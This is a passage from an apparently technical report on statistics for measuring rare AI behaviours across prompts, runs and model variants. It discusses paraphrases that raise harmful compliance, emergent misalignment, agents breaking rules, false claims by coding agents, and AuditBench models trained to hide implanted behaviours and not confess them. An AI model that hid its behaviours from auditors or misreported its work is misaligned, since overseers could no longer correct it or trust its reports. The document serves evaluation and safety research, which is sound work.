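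Results for the model Kimi K2.5 show why both measures are useful. When the team rewrote vague instructions to spell out what counted as success, Kimi's successes per task rose significantly, but the number of tasks it solved every time rose by a net nine, which was not significant. The team then gave Kimi plans drawn from its own earlier runs. Its success rate barely moved, from 55.5% to 56.7%, while the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, a significant net gain of 19 tasks. The second change mainly made Kimi more consistent, which the average alone would not have shown. These gains may be smaller in practice, because the team used the benchmark's scoring scripts to clarify the instructions and its true results to write the plans.

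The tests also showed that removing randomness doesn't reliably make agents consistent. At temperature 0, with software that kept batch size from affecting the output, two models reliably solved 20 and 19 more tasks, but a Qwen model reliably solved 20 fewer.

McNemar's test detects whether changes favour one direction, not how many tasks changed. For the two GPT-5 mini runs, its statistic is zero because 24 tasks changed each way. The test also needs enough changed tasks, which rare behaviours seldom provide. If a behaviour disappears from four prompts and appears on no new ones, χ² is 4 and the result looks significant, but the exact probability of a split at least that uneven is 12.5%. For small counts, evaluators should use the exact binomial version of the test.

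### Why agreement looks excellent for rare behaviours

Suppose a model shows an unwanted behaviour at random in 1% of runs on every prompt. Two runs of the same prompt will both be clean 98.01% of the time and both show the behaviour 0.01% of the time, so they will agree 98.02% of the time. If instead 1% of prompts always trigger the behaviour and the rest never do, two runs will always agree. These are the least and most consistent models possible at that rate, yet their agreement differs by less than two percentage points. C_out also barely separates them, at 0.96 for the first model and 1 for the second. When a rare behaviour is spread evenly over prompts, C_out is about 1 minus four times the rate, so it gives no information beyond the rate.

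Cohen's kappa, which the section on judges used to compare their verdicts, corrects for chance. If A is the observed agreement and A_c is the agreement that chance would produce,

κ = (A − A_c) / (1 − A_c)

For two runs with the same overall rate m, A_c is m² + (1 − m)². In the coding-agent example, where model A always makes a false claim on one prompt in 20 and model B makes it in 5% of runs on every prompt, the true values are:

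| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate | 5% | 5% |
| Agreement between two runs | 100% | 90.5% |
| Outcome consistency (C_out) | 1 | 0.81 |
| κ | 1 | 0 |

With many runs, kappa equals V / [m(1 − m)], the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts. It is therefore 1 for model A, where all the variation is between prompts, and 0 for model B, where none is.

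The correction also changes the picture in *ComponentBench*. These values of κ follow from the published pass rates and agreement:

| Model and control method | Pass rate | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, screenshots only | 52.5% | 82.7% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, screenshots only | 87.4% | 90.6% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, browser tools | 95.1% | 97.5% | 0.73 |

With screenshots only, Gemini's repeated runs agree on eight more tasks per hundred than GPT-5 mini's, but its κ is lower. Its higher agreement comes from passing more often. The 95% margins on κ are roughly ±0.09 for GPT-5 mini and ±0.16 for Gemini, so the data don't show which model is more consistent after correcting for chance agreement.

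### Why kappa is unstable near zero

Those margins grow as the rate approaches 0 or 1, because chance agreement approaches 100% and κ divides by the small remainder. Take 300 prompts, each run twice, with three occurrences in each set of 300 runs. Everything depends on how many prompts show the behaviour both times:

| Prompts with the behaviour in both runs | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
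| 1 | 98.7% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 |

Changing the result on one prompt moves κ by a third of its range, so a single judging error could make behaviour that looks random appear moderately consistent. If neither set contains an occurrence, observed and chance agreement are both 100% and κ is undefined (0/0). If only one set contains occurrences, κ is 0, however many there are.

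Other corrections don't solve this. In a study by Chatrath and colleagues, clinicians rated most reports as sound. The study argues that kappa understates agreement when one category dominates, and also reports Gwet's AC1, which was about 0.70. For two categories, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2m(1 − m), which is small for a rare category. A small correction can be reasonable for clinicians, who may agree that a report is sound because they have both checked it. But for a behaviour that occurs at random in 1% of runs, AC1 is about 0.98, which is as misleading as the raw agreement.

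### Rerunning the prompts that showed the behaviour

For a rare behaviour, the useful question is whether it comes back on the same prompt. The probability that a second run shows the behaviour, given that the first one did, is

recurrence = (m² + V) / m = m + κ(1 − m)

When m is small, recurrence is nearly equal to κ, but it is easier to understand and takes far fewer resources to measure. Recurrence is 100% for model A and 5% for model B.

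In the example with 300 prompts, a second run of the whole suite would take 300 runs, only three of which would retest prompts that had shown the behaviour. Evaluators could instead run each of those three prompts 100 times, again excluding the original occurrences. If the behaviour appeared in 98, 1 and 0 of the new runs, they would have found one prompt that triggers it dependably and two that rarely do. A single κ for the suite would hide that difference. But the reruns can't reveal triggers among the other 297 prompts, which have each been run only once.

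If the behaviour occurred at random in 1% of runs on every prompt, there would be only about a 3% chance that any prompt in the two-run comparison showed it twice. One confirmed repeat is therefore fair evidence that some prompts are more likely than others to trigger the behaviour, although it gives only a rough idea of how much more likely.

### When a consistency score is worth reporting

A consistency score is most informative when the behaviour is neither rare nor nearly universal, as with task success rates between about 10% and 90%. In that range, users can judge from it whether a retry is likely to help, and developers can judge whether they can reproduce a failure. Suites should report the score beside the success rate and separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. Consistency of steps matters to auditors who must check how an agent reached its result, and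 consistency of costs matters to whoever pays for the agent. None of these kinds of consistency is always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool would be of little use if it gave the same ideas every time.

For behaviours that appear in at most a few per cent of runs, evaluators should publish the rate with its interval, the number of prompts that showed the behaviour, and the counts from rerunning each of those prompts. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

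## Combining results across prompts

A suite's prompts represent all the requests that users might send, and Miller explicitly treats them as a random sample from that much larger population. Ten runs of one prompt therefore give evaluators less information than one run each of ten prompts, because the ten runs share a subject, a wording and whatever in the request leads the model to misbehave. If the sample happens to include too many prompts that trigger the behaviour, the suite's rate will be too high, and running the same prompts again won't correct it.

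### Variation between prompts and within them

Take a suite of N prompts with n runs each. V is the variance of the elicitation probabilities between prompts. W is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single run around its own prompt's probability. The variance of the measured behaviour rate is

Var(R̂) = V/N + W/(N · n)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each prompt twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

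V and W add up to R(1 − R), the variance of one run on a randomly chosen prompt. The share due to differences between prompts, ρ = V / [R(1 − R)], is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. It is the same quantity as κ with many runs. Putting it into the formula gives

Var(R̂) = [R(1 − R) / (N · n)] · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that N · n independent runs would have. The second is the design effect, which multiplies that variance because runs share prompts. With 30 prompts, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs give about as much precision as 55 independent ones.

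| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 100 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

The last column can never exceed N/ρ, which is 60 for the first two rows.

In the coding-agent example, the correlation is 1 for model A, whose false claims all come from one prompt, and 0 for model B. Model A's 400 runs are therefore equivalent to 20 independent runs, and model B's to 400. Both have a measured rate of 5%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.1% to 25% for A and 3% to 8% for B.

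Evaluators can compute the correct standard error without knowing ρ by averaging the runs of each prompt and using the N averages, as Miller recommends. Prompts that resemble each other need a similar adjustment. On MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions in ten languages, Miller found that the standard error for Anthropic models was 1.88 times as large after allowing for the shared questions. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, so the 2,500 items provide as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the ratio was 3.05, so the 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones.

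Even the adjusted error relies on the bell curve, which Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable for small tests with related questions. They instead give each group of questions its own rate, drawn from Beta(dR, d(1 − R)). A large d means the groups have similar rates. The correlation between results in the same group is 1/(d + 1), so it is 0.5 when d is 1.

When a behaviour never appears, the results can't show how correlated runs of the same prompt are. If 30 prompts are run 10 times each without showing the behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its rate if runs are independent, but about 10% if each prompt either always or never triggers it. Only the 10% limit holds for any correlation, because a randomly chosen prompt can't be more likely to avoid the behaviour for ten runs than for one. Its chance of avoiding it in all ten is at most 1 − R, where R is the chance that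 a randomly chosen prompt shows the behaviour in a single run. Evaluators who want a guarantee about the population of prompts should use 3/N, where N is the number of prompts.

### When more prompts beat more runs

With a fixed total number of runs, the second term of the variance stays the same and the first falls as N rises. More prompts are therefore always better for estimating the mean, provided that prompts differ and that new ones cost nothing. If each prompt costs a to write and each run costs b, the best number of runs per prompt is

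n = √[(a/b) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If creating a prompt takes as many resources as 25 runs, the best number of runs per prompt is 5 when the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, and about 50 when it is 0.01. Realistic agent tasks can take days to build, so it makes sense to run each one many times. When a model can write the prompts in seconds, one run per prompt is usually best.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to save runs, because it can increase the variance between prompts. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Temperature 0 rounds each chance to the nearer of 0 and 1, which removes the variation within prompts but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The problem is worse for a rare behaviour, because a prompt with a 1% probability of producing it will usually appear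 to have none.

Using the same prompts for two models makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts are hard for both. The variance of the difference falls by 2 · Cov/N, where Cov is the covariance of the two models' probabilities across prompts and N is the number of prompts. If these probabilities vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this removes half of the between-prompt variance of the difference. Sharing prompts barely improves the comparison when the models have different rare triggers.

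### Rewording the same request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which sampled 10,000 answers per request, also tested the effect of wording. The model Grok-3 wrote 25 paraphrases each for 309 of the 313 harmful requests and refused the other four, which concerned biological threats. The paraphrases were still harmful requests, but they used no tricks and resembled what different users might type. The paper then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each paraphrase, using an indirect method that needs far fewer runs than counting harmful answers.

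These are the results for two of the requests, one about spreading xenophobic attitudes and one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender:

| Model | Xenophobia, original | Xenophobia, worst of 25 | Gender, original | Gender, worst of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 | 0.0000001 | 0.0014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.14 |

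Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer about once in 5,000 runs when asked for "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", but in nearly half of runs when asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". Even if the other 24 paraphrases had all stayed at the original rate of 0.0002, the average over the 26 wordings would be 1.75%, almost 90 times that rate. When the rate is this low, the effects of rewording can't cancel out in the average, because a probability of 0.0002 can rise far more than it can fall.

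The smallest values in the table are too low to check by counting, but the team checked the large ones. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was higher with the paraphrase, rising from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

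This compares one wording with the worst of 25, so it doesn't show that a typical paraphrase is more dangerous than the original. Some paraphrases also softened the request, so part of the increase may come from asking for something milder. One user's plan to beat up a neighbour became a plan to "physically confront" him, and a request to trick a shop into giving a refund lost the word "trick". Softening can't explain the xenophobia example, where both wordings ask for the same thing.

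### Does the wording matter, or the scoring?

The earlier evidence on wording came from accuracy tests on models that are now old. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the format of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and option numbering. With ten formats on each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same template did not make the comparison fair. The researchers recommended reporting the range of scores over plausible formats.

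In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on paraphrased instructions for 39 tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatically generated paraphrases, they found two paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. In a smaller test, four OpenAI models scored higher with the benchmark's own instruction than their estimated average across paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. A published wording can therefore make a model look better than it is, perhaps because the model saw it in training. Models might likewise look safer than they are on published harmful requests, which developers may have trained them to refuse.

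Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Older tests often used one of two methods described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Log-likelihood scoring uses the probability that the model gives to a fixed answer, such as the letter A. Exact match searches the reply for the answer in a required format. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong when a new template changes how the model expresses it.

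Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, log-likelihood scoring gave Gemma-2 an accuracy between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings almost as stable as those from a model judge.

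These results considerably weaken the older figures. Mizrahi and colleagues scored their BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, and Sclar and colleagues mainly checked which valid answer the model ranked highest. But results on single questions can still change when the average is stable. Human annotators checked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether the model answered correctly depended on the template for 27% of questions overall, and for 48% in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but the gains and losses largely cancelled in the average.

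The scoring argument also doesn't account for the rewrite experiment, in which a model judge read complete answers and the wording changed whether the model helped or refused. A suite for rare behaviours should include several wordings of each request, even if its accuracy scores barely change with the template. But 25 wordings of one request still form a group, so the 7,725 paraphrases in that experiment provide far less information than 7,725 independent prompts would.

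### Five rules and what they measure

The mean is only one way to combine prompts. Jones and colleagues define three others. For M prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_M, they are

worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, …, p_M

behaviour frequency = the share of prompts with p above a threshold τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_M)

The behaviour rate is the mean, across prompts, of the probability of triggering the behaviour. It is easy to confuse with behaviour frequency, which counts only the prompts whose probability passes a threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour appears at least once when each prompt runs once. A quantile is the probability that a stated share of prompts do not exceed.

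The two coding agents score as follows on their 20 prompts:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5% | 5% |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 90th percentile | 0% | 5% |
| Worst-query risk | 100% | 5% |
| Aggregate risk, each prompt used once | 100% | 64% |

Model A's aggregate risk is 100% only because the 20 uses are sure to include its one bad prompt. If 20 users each picked a prompt at random from the suite, the chance of at least one false claim would be 64% for both models. For independent random uses, the average aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − R)^M, which depends only on the mean risk R and the number of uses M. Aggregate risk can be high even when every prompt looks safe individually. If every prompt has a 0.01% probability of producing the behaviour, worst-query risk is 0.01% and behaviour frequency at a 1% threshold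 is zero, but 50,000 uses have a 99% chance of producing at least one case.

Worst-query risk grows with the number of prompts, just as any-of-k grows with the number of runs. If one prompt in 1,000 reliably triggers the behaviour, a suite of 100 prompts has a 10% chance of including such a prompt, and a suite of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The maximums of two suites are comparable only if the suites have the same number of prompts. Jones and colleagues therefore use Q(M), defined so that only one prompt in M triggers the behaviour with probability Q(M) or higher, and extrapolate it to deployments far larger than the test.

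A fixed quantile doesn't rise systematically with the size of the suite, and its meaning is easy to explain. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the median accuracy across prompt templates as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as the low end for an inexperienced user. For the rate of an unwanted behaviour, the high quantiles describe the worst prompts. But a quantile doesn't depend on how extreme the values beyond it are, so the 95th percentile can be zero even if one prompt in 25 always triggers the behaviour.

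To save runs, Polo and colleagues gave each template a parameter θ and each question a difficulty β, and modelled the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + exp(β − θ)). After fitting the model to a small part of the results, they could predict the rest. On MMLU, a large exam benchmark, they estimated quantiles over 100 templates with only as many runs as it takes to test two. For a rare behaviour, nearly every result would be zero, so there would be very little information for fitting the model.

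Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the way to combine scores across prompts should depend on what the result is for. The maximum suits a developer who will stick to one template, while the average suits one describing a model in general. Their combined score multiplies the maximum by 1 minus the gap between the maximum and the average. In a rhyming test, Falcon-7B reached 0.74 with its best instruction but averaged 0.17, which gives a combined score of about 0.32. Developers can choose the wording of a product's instructions but not what users type, so a good result on the best wording gives little reassurance about misbehaviour.

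Rules based on single prompts also need more runs than the mean does. Suppose the 300 prompts in a suite each have a 5% chance of showing the behaviour on any run, and evaluators run each prompt ten times. About 9% of prompts will show the behaviour at least twice and so appear to have a rate of 20% or more. In 97% of such tests, the highest observed rate will be 30% or more. Estimating the top prompts' rates from fresh runs avoids this overestimate, and the rewrite team used fresh runs to check the worst paraphrases.

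### What changes when prompts are chosen to provoke

All five scores describe a model on a particular distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that users may find new applications and attackers may adapt. Their own experiments used very different distributions. For misuse, they used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, to write prompts meant to extract instructions for dangerous substances. For misaligned actions, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write ordinary instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. A rate of 1% on the misuse prompts would describe how often one kind of attack works, while the same rate on the ordinary instructions would describe how often a business might see the behaviour in normal use.

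If evaluators know how common each kind of request is, they can weight the prompts to match real traffic:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N, where the weights add up to 1

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. With equal variances and weights that sum to 1, N weighted prompts give the same precision as 1/(w₁² + … + w_N²) equally weighted ones. If one prompt among 30 carries half the weight, the suite is less precise than four equally weighted prompts would be.

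Weighting prompts by how often users send them doesn't work for prompts that testers found by searching for the behaviour, because nobody knows how often users would send those. The mean over such prompts mostly reflects how hard the testers searched and when they stopped. The maximum is still useful, because once fresh runs confirm it, the worst prompt in the population must be at least that bad. But the maximum depends on who searches and how many prompts they try. In one example from Jones and colleagues, prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a higher worst-query risk than the same number written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, but ten times as many Haiku prompts reached a higher risk still.

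Jones and colleagues also warn that a search can find a prompt so unusual that no user would ever send it, or miss a common trigger by looking in the wrong place. Evaluators should therefore report results for provoking prompts separately from results for realistic ones, and state how they found the provoking prompts and how many prompts they tried. Averaging 100 realistic prompts at 0.1% with 100 provoking ones at 40% gives about 20%, a rate that neither ordinary users nor attackers would experience.

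## Behaviours that appear in only some model variants

One model name usually covers many variants. These include the developer's own seeds, checkpoints and fine-tuned versions, as well as copies that other people compress, host on their own servers or put inside different agent software. Any of these differences can add or remove a behaviour.

### What the score is about

A score can describe one released model, a model family or a training method. Suppose a developer trains 20 variants that differ only in their seed. One makes false claims in 40% of runs and the other 19 never do, so the average is 2%. That average is wrong for every user, because each user's variant has a rate of either 40% or zero. It is useful to the developer as the expected rate for the next model trained the same way, but the count of affected variants is more informative. One affected variant in 20 is compatible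 with anything from about 0.1% to 25% of all models that the method would produce being affected.

An average for a family also needs weights. If the affected variant serves half of the family's traffic, the family's rate is 20%.

Hosting complicates the idea that a model is a single artefact. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that people use a service, defined by the model version, the provider and the time of measurement, among other things. They found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. They measured price, speed and compatibility, so their results don't show whether hosted copies also differ in safety. But a suite that tests one provider's service in March hasn't tested other providers' services, or the same service at other times.

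### Different seeds, different rates

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of a safety score comes from chance in training. They trained 150 small models, using 25 sets of pretraining data, three pretraining runs on each set, and two separate safety-training runs on each pretrained model. The choice of data explained 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse adversarial requests, the pretraining run explained 32%, and the safety-training seed explained 19%, although all three estimates have wide intervals.

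A single model is therefore a poor guide to a training method. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, their ranking reversed that of the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. The standard error of a dataset's score was 3.44 percentage points with one model and 1.99 with three separate pretraining runs, as expected if it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Repeating only the safety training would help much less. The published variance shares imply that an error of roughly 2.7 points would remain however many times it was repeated on one pretraining run. All these models had one billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less or more.

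Fine-tuning seeds matter too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, five times each with different seeds, and sent them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. The answers were also sampled randomly, so the seed may not explain the whole gap. Fine-tuning raised the share substantially in every combination of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect is much more dependable than its size.

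### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as telling some users to electrocute themselves. This was the first report of emergent misalignment. An affected model still answers many questions normally, and the same training data affects some models far more than others.

Domingues and colleagues measured the second kind of inconsistency with their EMERGE benchmark, excluding test questions from the same field as the fine-tuning data. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, their score is

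Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The score is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. A behaviour that rises from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, as does one that rises from zero to 50%. The table gives averages over the 13 fine-tuning datasets for six of the eight models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
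| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

An average over these models would not describe any of them accurately. The table also does not show which models are safer in general. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because the fine-tuning method adjusted only part of its unusual architecture, in which case a different method could still affect it. Ministral lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may just be mistakes.

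A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Most earlier studies used eight questions from Betley and colleagues and reported one rate. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the Δ scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The eight models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, but the fine-tuning raised discrimination by 0.18.

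Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the intervals leave out variation between seeds. The most extreme case in Fraser's study suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04 between seeds. If that applied here, averaging over 13 datasets would reduce it to about 0.011 per model, or 0.016 for the difference between two models. The gap between Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B is about that size, while the gap between Ministral and Gemma-4-31B is far larger.

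### Compressed copies

Models that run on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies in which each weight is rounded to one of a few values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their compressed copies on the same prompts. The nearly exact 8-bit copies served as a control. The judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts when these copies replaced the originals, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates hardly changed.

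The 4-bit copies produced two clear shifts in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a separate set of adversarial prompts, down from 45.0%, but also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Random weight changes of the same size had an average effect close to zero. A different 4-bit format shifted neither model, so "4-bit" is too broad a label for a safety score.

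Evaluators shouldn't treat changed verdicts alone as evidence of damage. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested the effect of compressing a model's cache, which stores its calculations for earlier tokens. Mistral-7B refused 35.6% of 320 harmful requests before compression and 33.4% with a 4-bit cache. The paper emphasises that 20.2% of the original refusals disappeared. Those were 23 requests, while 16 others changed from compliant answers to refusals. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. With a 2-bit cache, refusals fell to 18.4%, a drop that chance can't explain.

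The measured effect of compression can also depend on the scoring method. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested whether eight small models preferred a correct answer to an invented one. For one model, on the same questions, 4-bit compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored the probability of each answer's text, but lowered it by 13.6 points when they asked the model for an answer letter. They also found that 8-bit models' answers depend on which other prompts share a batch. Rearranging the batch changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as compression did, so a fair comparison also needs to hold the batches fixed.

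### The same model in different software

An agent's model works inside a harness, the software that assembles its context and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had seven versions, one with complete instructions and six with a goal, some context or a rule left vague or missing. Three runs of each combination made 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task without breaking any of its rules.

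On the incomplete versions, moving from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Averaged over all five models, the same move lowered success by only 0.8 points, from 20.7% to 19.9%. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the two harnesses are interchangeable. The two single-model changes are examples from 30 possible ones, and both were measured on the same 48 tasks, so the effects might well be smaller on new tasks.

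Harnesses also differed in how consistently they succeeded. Codex succeeded in at least one of three runs on 36.1% of the incomplete versions and in all three on 9.7%. NullClaw succeeded at least once on fewer versions (28.1%) but in all three runs on more (12.1%).

The instructions had an even larger effect. Agents broke a rule in 1.3% of runs with complete instructions, 53.4% when the rules were ambiguous and 95.3% when the request left the rules out. The 95.3% figure mostly shows that agents can't follow rules they haven't been told. The 53.4% figure is more worrying, and a suite with only well-written tasks would miss it. Both GPT models led with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth among the five models on average across the incomplete versions. *AM-Bench* therefore supports claims about a particular model in a particular harness, but only much weaker claims about the model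 or the harness alone.

### A thousand comparisons

A behaviour can appear in only some variants by luck. If 20 variants all have a true rate of 0.1% and evaluators run each one 300 times, about five will show the behaviour and 15 will not, even though their true rates are identical. Occurrences concentrated in one variant are stronger evidence of a real difference. If the behaviour appears three times in total, all three would come from the same variant by chance only once in 400 times.

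Evaluators who test many behaviours will see some unlikely patterns by chance. Testing 20 variants against the original model on 50 behaviours takes 1,000 comparisons. If no real differences existed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce about 50 false alarms. Very rare behaviours produce fewer false alarms because a count of one or two can't reach significance in an exact test, but this also means the test misses real differences.

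For example, Abbas and colleagues compared models' calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, before and after compression. Of 80 changes, 11 had intervals that excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about four. Some of the 11 are probably real, but we can't tell which from the intervals, and the changes had no consistent direction.

The strictest remedies limit the chance of even one false finding. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, each needs a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) below 0.00005. Holm's method, which both Kaya and Abbas's team used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

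False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. In the procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, evaluators sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, choose an acceptable share q, and find the largest i for which

pᵢ ≤ i · q / m

Evaluators then report every finding up to the last p-value that passes. If q, the target false discovery rate, is 10% and the 20th smallest of 1,000 p-values is the last to pass, the cut-off is 0.002. The guarantee on that rate holds for independent comparisons and for some kinds of positive correlation, but not for every pattern of correlation that variants with shared prompts might produce.

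Alternatively, evaluators can repeat the flagged comparisons on fresh runs and keep only those that are significant again in the same direction. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 differences are real, and the test detects each one 80% of the time at the 5% level. With roughly bell-shaped test results, the expected findings are:

| Method | Real differences found, of 20 | False findings, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
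| 5% level, no correction | 16 | 49 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | 0.05 |
| False-discovery control at 10% | 5 | 0.6 |
| 5% level, then fresh runs for all 65 flagged | 13 | 1 |

Fresh runs work far better here and require only 6.5% more testing. Evaluators should also use new prompts, because a result that repeats on the old ones may be specific to those prompts. Kaya found two large shifts in opposite directions on 200 development prompts, then tested 400 new ones. Llama's shift held at 10.3 points, while Qwen3-4B's shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction.

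Evaluators should not use these corrections to dismiss a confirmed case of a dangerous behaviour, because the corrections apply only to claims that rates differ between variants.

### Finding a behaviour that somebody put there

A list of 50 behaviours covers only what its writers thought of. Auditors look for the rest by questioning a model freely, but when they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model has no other behaviours of concern or their method missed them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this testable in *AuditBench* by implanting behaviours for auditors to find. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

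A language model acting as an investigator then questioned each target and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each target and each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many text fragments for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

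Those averages hide behaviours that one method nearly always finds and another nearly always misses. Ordinary chat identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. On one target, it found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs, while two other tools found it in 15 of 16. At ordinary chat's rate, five repeated audits of that target would all miss the bias about 72% of the time. How the team trained the targets mattered as much. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group, which the team trained on invented documents about the behaviour, and 22.2% on the hardest, which it trained on example conversations and penalised more strongly for confessing.

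These results measure an auditing method's sensitivity to known behaviours. They don't measure its false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a behaviour to find, and an investigator told to make ten guesses would make ten even about a model that had none.

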